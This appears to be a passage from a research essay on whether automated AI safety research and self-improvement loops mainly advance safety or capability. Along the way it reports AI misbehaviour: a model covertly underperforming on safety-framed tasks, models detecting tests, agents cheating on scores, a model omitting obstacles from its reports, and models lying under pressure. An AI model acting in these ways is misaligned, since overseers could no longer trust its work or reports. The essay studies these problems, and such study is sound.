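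OpenAI published figures on its own acceleration on the same day. *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (The Next Web) reports that the company's researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day they worked themselves, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy, so OpenAI could still slow down even though its research was speeding up.

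In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose building AI systems that are good at doing research with people, and they reject full automation as a goal. Developers would create benchmarks and training data for collaborative skills, such as finding problems, designing experiments and analysing errors, as they have for coding. People would stay involved at every step and could steer the work.

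Weston and Foerster say that humans and AI improving AI together would be both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. They also argue that some harms come from too little capability. In their view, jailbreaks work because models do not understand that someone is jailbreaking them, so more capable models could be safer.

This is a claim of progress in both safety and capability. It would count as differential progress only if co-improvement helped safety more than capability, and Weston and Foerster offer no measure of either. Their position paper includes no experiment to test whether collaboration is faster or safer. They expect AI to keep becoming more intelligent and do not propose slowing down. They also expect that co-improvement, if it succeeds, will end in a superintelligence able to improve itself.

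### From a general need to a particular project

A laboratory could be right that it needs automated safety research and still pick a project that mostly speeds up its capability work. It would have to estimate the project's effects on both safety and capability to know whether the project is differential, and none of the three companies' documents includes such estimates.

Carlsmith responds to the worry about acceleration by pointing out that safety researchers can focus on using AI labour well once it exists, without making it arrive sooner. He would also often support speeding up applications that are especially relevant to safety, particularly where they overlap little with capability research.

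The need for AI labour is a good argument for spending more of today's AI labour on safety, but a weaker one for building better self-improvement loops. The AAR study is a fairly good example of the first, because it put an existing model to work on safety. The DGM is closer to the second, because its purpose is to produce better agents, and better coding agents are useful for nearly all AI research.

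Carlsmith also doubts that safety researchers should hold back much for fear of advancing capability. Companies already spend enormous sums on capability, so a safety project probably adds little, and a meaningful safety benefit could easily outweigh what it adds. This argument is persuasive for a small group studying a narrow problem, but less so for a frontier laboratory, whose own spending is a large part of the total, or for a published method that many capability teams could adopt. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen expects automation to speed up capability more than alignment. If so, the need for AI labour in safety work would not guarantee that safety keeps up.

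Companies could also use the argument as cover. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen but says people should judge whether the idea is right separately from how others might misuse it. Greenblatt and Stastny worry about a bias toward continued scaling, "with safety as a possible excuse". Pachocki says the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. None of them offers a test for whether a company is using the argument honestly.

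### If slowing down is possible

The case for accepting extra capability gets weaker as a slowdown becomes more realistic. In the invented example above, a laboratory that can wait two extra years per generation no longer has to automate its safety research. The strength of the case therefore depends largely on whether laboratories can't slow down or just don't want to do so alone.

Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, describes a framing from an AI safety event in October 2026 that treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone would be better off if nobody started RSI, but each company or country does better by starting it, whatever the others do. Anthropic's position fits this framing, since it would stop if the others verifiably stopped. Some people at the event said the framing was wrong. A laboratory that thought starting RSI would probably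 end with everyone losing control, itself included, would have little to gain by going first and could have reason to hold back even if others didn't.

Conitzer also objects to the plan itself. He welcomes AI help with alignment, but says fully automating the research "seems a contradiction in terms". The system that people hand the work to is the last one they align, and they have to get that right themselves. He thinks automated alignment would be better than nothing if RSI goes ahead anyway, but that relying on it would be a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

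Carlsmith's version partly avoids this objection, because his alignment MVP lets people keep checking the work. Researchers could let automated work proceed and step in when they find a problem. Conitzer doubts people could keep up if RSI took off, since the process might be too fast or too complex for them to judge.

Greenblatt and Stastny do plan for a full handover, so the objection applies to them more directly. They reply that the first AI systems need not be perfectly aligned. If those systems are good enough, they will make their successors better aligned and wiser, and the process will correct itself. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this is possible, but they don't know how good the first systems would have to be.

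Supporters' best reply to the call for a slowdown is that automation makes a short one more valuable. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times human speed, a one-month pause would give each AI system the equivalent of two and a half years of research time, if computing power and experiments did not hold the work up. Carlsmith similarly argues that automated safety research would shorten the delay needed in capability work, but that extra time would still be extremely valuable because doing the research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous. A laboratory that accepts this reasoning has reason to put its AI labour into safety and delay its next increase in scale, which would help safety without requiring any extra capability.

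## The case that the gains are mostly general capability

Critics of safety-targeted loops doubt supporters' assumption that safety gains are distinct from gains in general competence even when the two occur together. They argue that many safety tests mostly measure capability, and that the same missing skills limit both safety research and capability research. They also expect automation to speed up capability more than safety, and companies to fix many of the targeted failures anyway because customers pay for the fixes.

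### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether more capable models also score higher on safety benchmarks. On benchmarks where they do, a developer can raise the safety score by training a larger model and advertise the increase as safety progress.

They ran 26 openly available chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They rescaled every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

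capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. In a separate set of base models, which have had no chat training, it correlated at 0.965 with the computing power used in training.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For n models with no ties, where d is the gap between a model's two ranks,

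ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety, the two rankings differ by one place for two of the models, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 0.9.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, which is a rough guide to what counts as high. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. In these results for chat models, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

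| Safety area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Hallucination | HaluEval (recognizing hallucinated text) | 0.57 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96* |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 0.20* |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI (deliberately tricky sentences) | 0.82 |
| Adversarial robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
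| Adversarial robustness | GCG (computer-generated jailbreaks) | −0.28 |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Overseeing stronger models | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.78 |
| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy | Model-written questions | −0.67 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity part | −0.88 |

*Correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, not with the capability score.

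Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. The two calibration measures show how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement,

where refinement is the average of p(1 − p), and p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Imagine one model that is 60% confident about everything and right 60% of the time, and another that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better. The second model scores better only because it knows more. RMS calibration error leaves out the refinement part, which is why it says much less about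 accuracy.

Benchmarks are sometimes misused despite their creators' warnings. BBQ, a test of social bias, pairs ambiguous questions, which reveal bias, with questions that the text clearly answers. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported these scores as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

These results are mixed evidence about safety-targeted loops. The AARs reduced ten failures, including sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The more capable models in this sample tended to do worse on both of those, so general capability gain is a poor explanation for the AARs' progress on them. The critics have a better case on hallucination. HaluEval's correlation with capability ranged from 0.18 for question answering to 0.89 for dialogue, so the choice of test could determine whether a loop appears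 to have improved safety or competence.

Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of differences in score. A benchmark on which the best model beats the worst by one point can have the same correlation with capability as one on which the gap is fifty points. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the study, argued that the slope, or how much a safety score rises when capability rises, is what matters for safetywashing. This slope is the β in the above-trend reading of differential progress, and a developer would have to estimate it separately.

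In the same discussion, adamk cautioned that the correlations do not show a causal link. They depend on which models and capability benchmarks the researchers chose, and may not hold for stronger models or new safety methods. Another commenter suggested that safety work may explain part of the correlation, because newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety work too. adamk and colleagues consider it ideal to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so a high correlation can be a sign of past success in safety research. They advise safety researchers to leave properties that improve with scale to capability researchers and work on the others.

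The models in the study are now old, but newer evidence also suggests that safety has several components. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and what the researchers call contextual harm. A single safety score could easily hide a gain on one factor and a loss on another.

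Leading models also differ widely in ways that capability alone doesn't explain. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which tested how often agents cheat to get a good score. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they were given. Open models generally did worse at resisting manipulation, and they are often less capable, so capability may still account for some of the gap.

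A newer, more capable model can even do worse on some safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance drop during development, so it adjusted the model's refusals. The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Researchers can avoid much of the safetywashing problem by testing the same model before and after a safety change, as the AAR study did, and measuring its capability both times. Ren and colleagues accept that even a Brier score may isolate calibration when the model stays the same. But they doubt that researchers will keep the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better model is an easy way to raise the score. They cite research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures,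 where early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability but later ones drifted away from them.

### Shared bottlenecks

Even a real gain in a skill that safety research needs may help capability research just as much. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to develop skills such as judgment on messy conceptual questions sooner. Critics reply that AI research in general lacks the same skills. Models are unreliable on tasks without a known right answer and reason poorly about vague problems. These weaknesses hamper an agent designing a better training method as well as one assessing a safety plan.

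*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support from outside the safety debate. It describes judging whether a research idea is sound, before spending time and computing power on it, as a fundamental bottleneck for AI research agents. It tests this skill on 1,099 ordinary machine learning proposals.

A skill may also be hard to improve in isolation. Training on logic problems has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to "think step by step", a seemingly minor way to get better answers, helped lead to today's reasoning models. A technique that made models better at philosophy might also make them better at planning research. If it didn't, another developer could try adapting it for that purpose.

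Any resulting acceleration would leave less time for other safety efforts, including some that AI can do little to speed up. Suppose countries need 36 months to negotiate an agreement on AI and build the technology to verify it, and a dangerous capability is 40 months away. If a safety project makes AI research 15% faster overall, the dangerous capability arrives in just under 35 months, before the agreement is ready. The project would have to produce a large safety benefit to make up for that.

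Critics also doubt that a lack of skill is what prevents people from handing safety research to AI. People would also have to trust the AI systems, and current models can still be sycophantic or dishonest. More capable models may acquire research skills without special effort, but they may not become trustworthy as easily. If so, working directly on alignment would do at least as much to make a handover possible, and would probably accelerate AI capabilities less.

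The reason for starting this kind of safety project is that companies have neglected a skill that a small team could improve. That is in some tension with Carlsmith's reply that a safety project adds little to what companies already spend on capability. If the skill also matters for capability, the team may have found an easy capability gain that the companies missed.

The critics make several concessions that weaken their position. They accept that philosophical skill probably helps alignment more than it helps ordinary AI research, and that alignment work can raise capability too, since an agent that cheats less is also a more useful researcher. They don't claim to know that speeding up safety-relevant skills is harmful on balance, but they think it takes unnecessary risks when other projects look equally promising, such as making models less able to tell when they are in a safety test.

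The main question is whether anyone can improve a narrow skill in a language model without finding a general method that works for other skills. Some critics say that successful examples would change their minds. The AAR study isn't quite such an example, because its methods mostly changed how small models tended to behave and did not give them a new skill. For the same reason, this objection applies much less to the AARs' training methods than to Demski's proposal for better reasoning or to Greenblatt and Stastny's plan.

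### Does automation favour capability?

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research because capability is easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark, the best published result was around 20% when the test appeared in 2024. By early 2026, several systems had passed 85%. Researchers have no comparable test for most of what they want from an aligned system, such as accepting correction and not seeking power.

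Where alignment tests do exist, models may behave differently because they recognize them. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, but it said so in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed that internal activity, misaligned behaviour rose modestly.

Alignment researchers also have to settle questions that capability researchers can mostly ignore, such as what it means for a system to be aligned, or how it should handle conflicting instructions from the people it answers to. Lermen sees a circular problem in automating alignment research. People could not read everything that thousands of automated researchers produce, so they would need a trustworthy AI system to check the work, but building such a system is one of the goals of that research.

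A simple model shows how much this could matter. If AI makes a share v of research s times faster and the rest stays at human speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − v) + v/s).

Suppose, for illustration with made-up numbers, that AI can do 90% of capability research but only half of alignment research, and that it does this work 10 times as fast as people. Capability research would then become about 5.3 times as fast, and alignment research about 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the speed of alignment research until someone found a way to automate the other half.

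The AAR study is the best evidence against a strong version of Lermen's argument, because AI agents made rapid progress on alignment failures that had usable scores. It provides little evidence about the parts of alignment that worry Lermen most, which mostly lack such scores.

Lermen also overstates how reliable capability scores are. According to the paper, capability research has the advantage that a model can't fake high performance, but Gray Swan's results show that agents sometimes get good scores without doing the task. Capability researchers have to guard against cheating too, although they can often find out fairly quickly whether a program works.

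A model's judgment of research ideas is harder to score than either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four safety researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

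The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Each model's score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance could explain almost all of them. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Baig and colleagues caution that the small number of pairs makes it hard to rank the models.

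These results are fairly good evidence that gains in general capability have not yet brought good judgment about safety research. They are less conclusive about whether models could judge it well under better conditions. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the human researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable used little reasoning and had no web search. The task was also hard for the researchers, whose estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues filtered the results.

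Models do much better when they can run experiments. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

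The contrast between TASTE and TasteVal may be due more to feedback than to the subject of the research, so it may support Lermen less than it seems to. In TasteVal, a model could try an idea, see what happened and change course, whereas in TASTE it had to judge a plan without testing it. Models also seem to be poor at judging general AI research without testing it. In *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, frontier models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would attract citations, although citations are a flawed measure of quality. This weakness affects safety research more if more of it has to proceed without quick feedback.

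OpenAI has found another way in which AI labour could favour capability. Its researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capability research. The model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria on the safety version and 16% on the capability version, Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). It may have treated the safety tasks as suspicious and underperformed instead of refusing openly, which is a simpler explanation than strategic sabotage, for which there is no evidence. OpenAI did not see the problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may be fixable. Until it is fixed, a laboratory that divided the model's time equally between safety and capability could get less out of the safety half.

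Lermen's argument is in some tension with the shared-bottleneck argument. If capability researchers can rely on scores and need less judgment, better AI judgment should help safety research more, which is roughly Demski's reason for working on it. If both kinds of research need judgment equally, improving it gives safety no advantage. Critics can combine the two arguments by saying that better judgment would speed up both kinds of research, while capability research also has a faster route that requires little judgment. But then they can't say that every improvement in judgment mainly helps capability research.

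### What customers already pay for

Companies have a commercial reason to fix many of the failures that safety-targeted loops address, because customers don't want an agent that invents facts or misunderstands instructions. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI presented the model as its most aligned yet and told customers they could delegate work to it with more confidence. When OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would prioritize making its models nicer to work with, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

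A safety team that fixes such a failure first may therefore gain little time, while making the product more useful and bringing in more money for capability research.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main precedent. In a typical version, people compare two answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. It gives each answer a reward r, such that

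probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Developers then train the language model to produce answers that earn a high reward. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want. But people prefer answers that are competent as well as honest and harmless, and a single reward reflects all three qualities. The method became a standard part of making commercial chatbots.

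Ren and colleagues' results fit this history. Scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 0.62 correlation with capability. On MT-Bench, which uses AI models to grade conversations, some of the best base models beat many chat models. Greater capability could therefore partly replace the training meant to align models with human preferences.

Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, has defended the research. In a passage quoted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he argues that RLHF was not very important commercially at the time, because simpler methods worked nearly as well. As it became more important, it also became more certain that someone else would have developed it. He expects capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress. The essay replies that markets approach efficiency only when well-informed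 people compete hard, so a useful idea can go unused for some time until somebody demonstrates it.

If companies would have adopted RLHF six months later anyway, safety researchers brought forward both its safety and commercial benefits by six months. It would then be wrong to blame them for all the later growth of chatbots or credit them with all the later improvements in model behaviour. The lasting effect depends on how people used those six months. Developers might have used the extra revenue to scale up sooner, while safety researchers might have used the better models to discover problems earlier.

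The commercial argument is therefore most useful for choosing which failures to work on. Companies have a strong incentive to reduce obvious errors, but a weaker one to stop a model from behaving well only when it recognizes a test, since customers may never notice. They may even have an incentive to make models more sycophantic, because some users like being agreed with. Demand also doesn't guarantee a timely fix. Customers presumably want to know when an agent has run into trouble, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was more likely than its predecessor to omit this information.

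## Whether reducing hallucination adds honesty or knowledge

A fall in hallucination could support either side of the dispute. If a model has become more honest, supporters of safety-targeted loops can fairly call that safety progress. If it has simply learned more, critics can call it capability gain. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show which has happened, partly because people use the word for four different problems:

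- the model does not know the answer
- it guesses instead of admitting that it does not know
- it makes claims that the document it is working from does not support
- it states something that contradicts what it otherwise treats as true

Suppose a user uploads a company report and asks when the chief executive was born. If the model never learned the date, it may make one up. The model may also claim that the report gives the date when it does not. Or it may give the right date when asked neutrally, but a later one when the user wants a press release that makes the chief executive sound younger.

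These problems need different fixes. Giving a model more facts or a search tool fills gaps in its knowledge. Rewarding "I don't know" reduces guessing, and training the model to keep to its source reduces unsupported claims. Training it to give the same answer under pressure makes it more honest. Of these fixes, only filling knowledge gaps lets the model answer more questions correctly.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, classify the press release case as lying rather than hallucination, and measure it separately from accuracy. They give a model a reason to say something false, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A statement that contradicts that belief is a lie, even if the belief is wrong. A model can therefore be honest even when it is mistaken, and being well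 informed doesn't guarantee that it is honest.

Across 27 models from 2025 or earlier, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model with no stable belief about a fact can't be caught lying about it, so small models that know little have fewer chances to lie. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that more knowledge will make a model more honest.

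### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace gaps in knowledge and guessing to different stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The researchers compare writing valid statements with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. A model can do the sorting by checking whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. They prove that, apart from some usually small corrections,

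error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

True statements are hard to tell from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. For example, a person's birthday can't be predicted from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so if two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher. Developers use these scores to decide which models and training methods to keep, so they end up selecting for guessing.

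A lower error count doesn't show whether a model has become more knowledgeable or more honest. In an invented example, a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10% of its guesses right. One developer teaches it 20 more answers, while another instead trains it to decline 20 of the questions it can't answer. If the model still gets 10% of its remaining guesses right, either change cuts its errors from 36 to 18.

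| | Original model | Learns 20 answers | Declines 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Correct | 64 | 82 | 62 |
| Wrong | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Declined | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Correct minus wrong | 28 | 64 | 44 |

Both developers halved the errors, but only the first added knowledge. An improvement loop that selected for accuracy would keep the first change and reject the second, because the second makes the model decline to answer two questions it had guessed correctly.

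One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and declining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. It should answer only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. This makes declining worthwhile, but it doesn't stop a loop from adding knowledge instead. Learning an answer always earns one point more than declining the question, whatever the penalty. To find out how much of a gain came from honesty, researchers still have to measure what the model knows before and after.

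### What declining costs in practice

The example assumes that the model can tell which questions it can't answer, but real models can do this only partly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce guessing on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

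The method cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors and lost some accuracy. The models therefore look worse on accuracy alone, but clearly better if a wrong answer counts against them as much as a right one counts for them.

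Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. When the models were told there was no penalty, each picked the better of its two answers instead of declining to answer, and accuracy rose by one or two points for all four models. Having a model check its own answers can thus reduce false statements or slightly raise capability, depending on the instructions.

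Developers can also build the trade-off into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answering "I don't know." The size of that reward controlled the balance between accuracy and avoiding wrong answers. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

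Some developers now report the two separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models' SimpleQA results, taken from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks. The small model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, but all three figures together show that the newer model guesses far less and that its advantage has little to do with knowledge.

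One way to isolate guessing is to take the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measure the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. That share was 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. In the invented example, the share stays at 100% when the model learns 20 answers and falls to 47% when the model instead declines 20 questions.

This measure can mislead too. If the model that declined 20 questions later learned those 20 answers, it would have 82 correct answers, 18 wrong and none declined. The share would climb back to 100%, although the model had made no new errors. High accuracy and a high hallucination rate can therefore occur together. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience in April 2026, yet was confidently wrong nearly nine times out of ten on questions beyond its knowledge.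 Readers need the number of correct, wrong and declined answers to interpret either figure.

OpenAI also argues that a model needs much less computing power to estimate its confidence than to answer accurately. A small model that can't process Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in it, while a model with some ability in Māori has to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. If this is right, models can become more honest about uncertainty without becoming more capable, which fits the earlier finding that calibration error barely correlates with capability. Models with more knowledge would still need to express uncertainty, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

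### What the automated loops improved

The AAR study included separate loops for guessing (which it called "concealing uncertainty"), unsupported claims ("hallucination") and false statements under pressure ("deception").

The loop targeting concealed uncertainty trained Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its benchmarks tested whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy and whether it declined unanswerable questions. The best method closed 39% of the gap to a perfect score. It also improved the model's handling of uncertainty on held-out science questions, and the gain persisted on a model about twice the size. The AARs began mainly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy good answers. They later switched to preference optimization, which also trains it away from bad ones, because that worked better.

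The loop for hallucination worked on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and closed 40% of the gap. Chen and colleagues defined hallucination as making claims that a given source does not support. The model had to answer from a document, summarize it or check a claim against it. They designed the score so that the model couldn't raise it by refusing, hedging or rejecting every claim. The trained model again beat the untrained one on the held-out benchmark, which tests whether a summary agrees with its source. The method also worked on a model 2.7 times as large.

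This second loop is hard to classify. The document supplies the facts, so memorizing more of them would help little. But the model could improve by reading better, which would be a gain in capability, and the capability check did not test reading. A gain in general competence is an unlikely explanation, since this was one of the methods that made the model clearly worse at following instructions. The improvement is most likely narrow, some mixture of a better habit and better reading.

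None of the 28 human researchers proposed a method for either failure, so the study can't show whether the AARs did better than people on them.

The Petri audits offer a more direct comparison. In the week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, misinformation was one of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues report how much of each gap two versions of the model closed. They accepted one and rejected the other for refusing too many harmless requests.

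| Failure | Accepted version | Rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |

The AARs made the model much more open about uncertainty but only slightly less prone to misinformation, even in the version that refused too much. We would expect this if training can quickly change how a model reports what it knows but can't easily supply missing facts. However, this is only one run, and an audit for misinformation could also pick up false claims that a model makes knowingly.

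### A loop that aimed at knowledge

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, ran a self-improvement loop to address the remaining problem, gaps in knowledge. They started with Qwen3.8-27B and a very simple scaffold. The agent could rewrite its scaffold, train its model or do both. Each accepted version took over improving itself, and the loop ran for up to ten three-hour rounds.

In one run, Qu and colleagues asked the agent to use knowledge more accurately, without naming a benchmark or showing it any scores. The agent first changed its scaffold, which raised its accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, and accuracy reached 88%. They present the result as a capability gain and as evidence of sustained recursive improvement.

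Qu and colleagues scored only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the agent became better at recognizing what it did not know. A company could still have described the same result as a safety gain by saying that the loop cut factual failures by a third, since the share of questions the agent failed to answer correctly fell from 18% to 12%. The agent's goal even included the words "calibrate confidence", which sound like a request for honesty.

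The agent can't have learned many new facts from 48 examples, so it probably became better at finding or using information it could already reach. That is still a capability, and it is useful for research. But the agent's general ability did not increase. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 12.2 points, although it solved four more of 30 competition mathematics problems. The size of the SimpleQA gain is uncertain because there was only one run and each three-point step amounts to 15 questions.

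In another run, Qu and colleagues named SimpleQA as the target and let the agent request its scores. Accuracy fell to 65.6%. The agent may have made more errors or declined more often, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

A loop can also target hallucination without changing the model that answers. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) used language models to repeatedly propose and refine programs that detect likely hallucinations. The best detectors achieved a relative improvement of up to 6.7% over existing ones in how reliably they ranked false answers as more suspicious than true ones. They also worked on kinds of data not used in the search. A detector adds no facts to the model, but a developer could use it to withhold doubtful answers or to choose the best of several, as in the experiment with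 two answers.

### Which fixes count as differential progress

The steady-capability and above-trend readings both separate knowledge from honesty fairly well. In the invented example, each new answer removes 0.9 errors on average. If that is the usual trend, learning 20 answers removes the expected 18 errors, so none of that improvement is above trend. Declining 20 questions also removes 18 errors but adds no knowledge, so all of that improvement is above trend.

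| Fix | Steady-capability reading | Above-trend reading |
|---|---|---|
| More facts or better search | Does not count | Counts only if errors fall by more than the new knowledge explains |
| Declining when unsure | Counts, if the capability test does not reward guessing | Counts |
| Keeping to the source | Probably counts, but needs a test of reading skill | Probably counts |
| Honesty under pressure | Counts if general abilities hold steady | Counts, since honesty did not rise with scale in the MASK results |

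The choice of capability test matters most when a model reduces hallucination by declining to answer. A test that scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer will show a loss of capability even when the model knows as much as before. A capability check based on such a test could reject a real improvement in honesty, or push a self-improvement loop towards methods that train the model to guess when it doesn't know.

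On the head-start reading, a fix counts as differential safety progress only if it speeds up safeguards more than dangerous capabilities. Better search or recall is unlikely to qualify, because it helps an agent do any kind of research. Training a model to admit uncertainty is more likely to qualify. If Demski is right that mistakes in safety research stay hidden for longer, safety researchers gain more from an assistant that flags uncertain answers. But capability researchers benefit too, and customers already pay for reliable answers, so companies would probably make much of this progress anyway.

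Honesty under pressure may be the strongest candidate for differential safety progress, because the person using the model sometimes wants the false statement. A customer who asks for a misleading press release has no reason to pay for a model that refuses to write it. Companies have less commercial reason to train this kind of honesty, so a safety team that does so is more likely to add something that would not have come soon anyway. This honesty would also help people hand safety research to AI systems, since they need honest reports most when the truth is unwelcome, for example when an experiment shows that a model isn't ready for release.

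## Whether reliable tool use mainly helps oversight or self-improvement

An agent can also be wrong about its own actions. If a coding agent stops claiming to have run tests it never ran, people can rely more on its reports, which is a safety gain. It also becomes a better programmer, which critics count as a capability gain. The DGM's hallucination experiment is the obvious test case because it used a self-improvement loop to fix this failure.

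### The hallucination experiment

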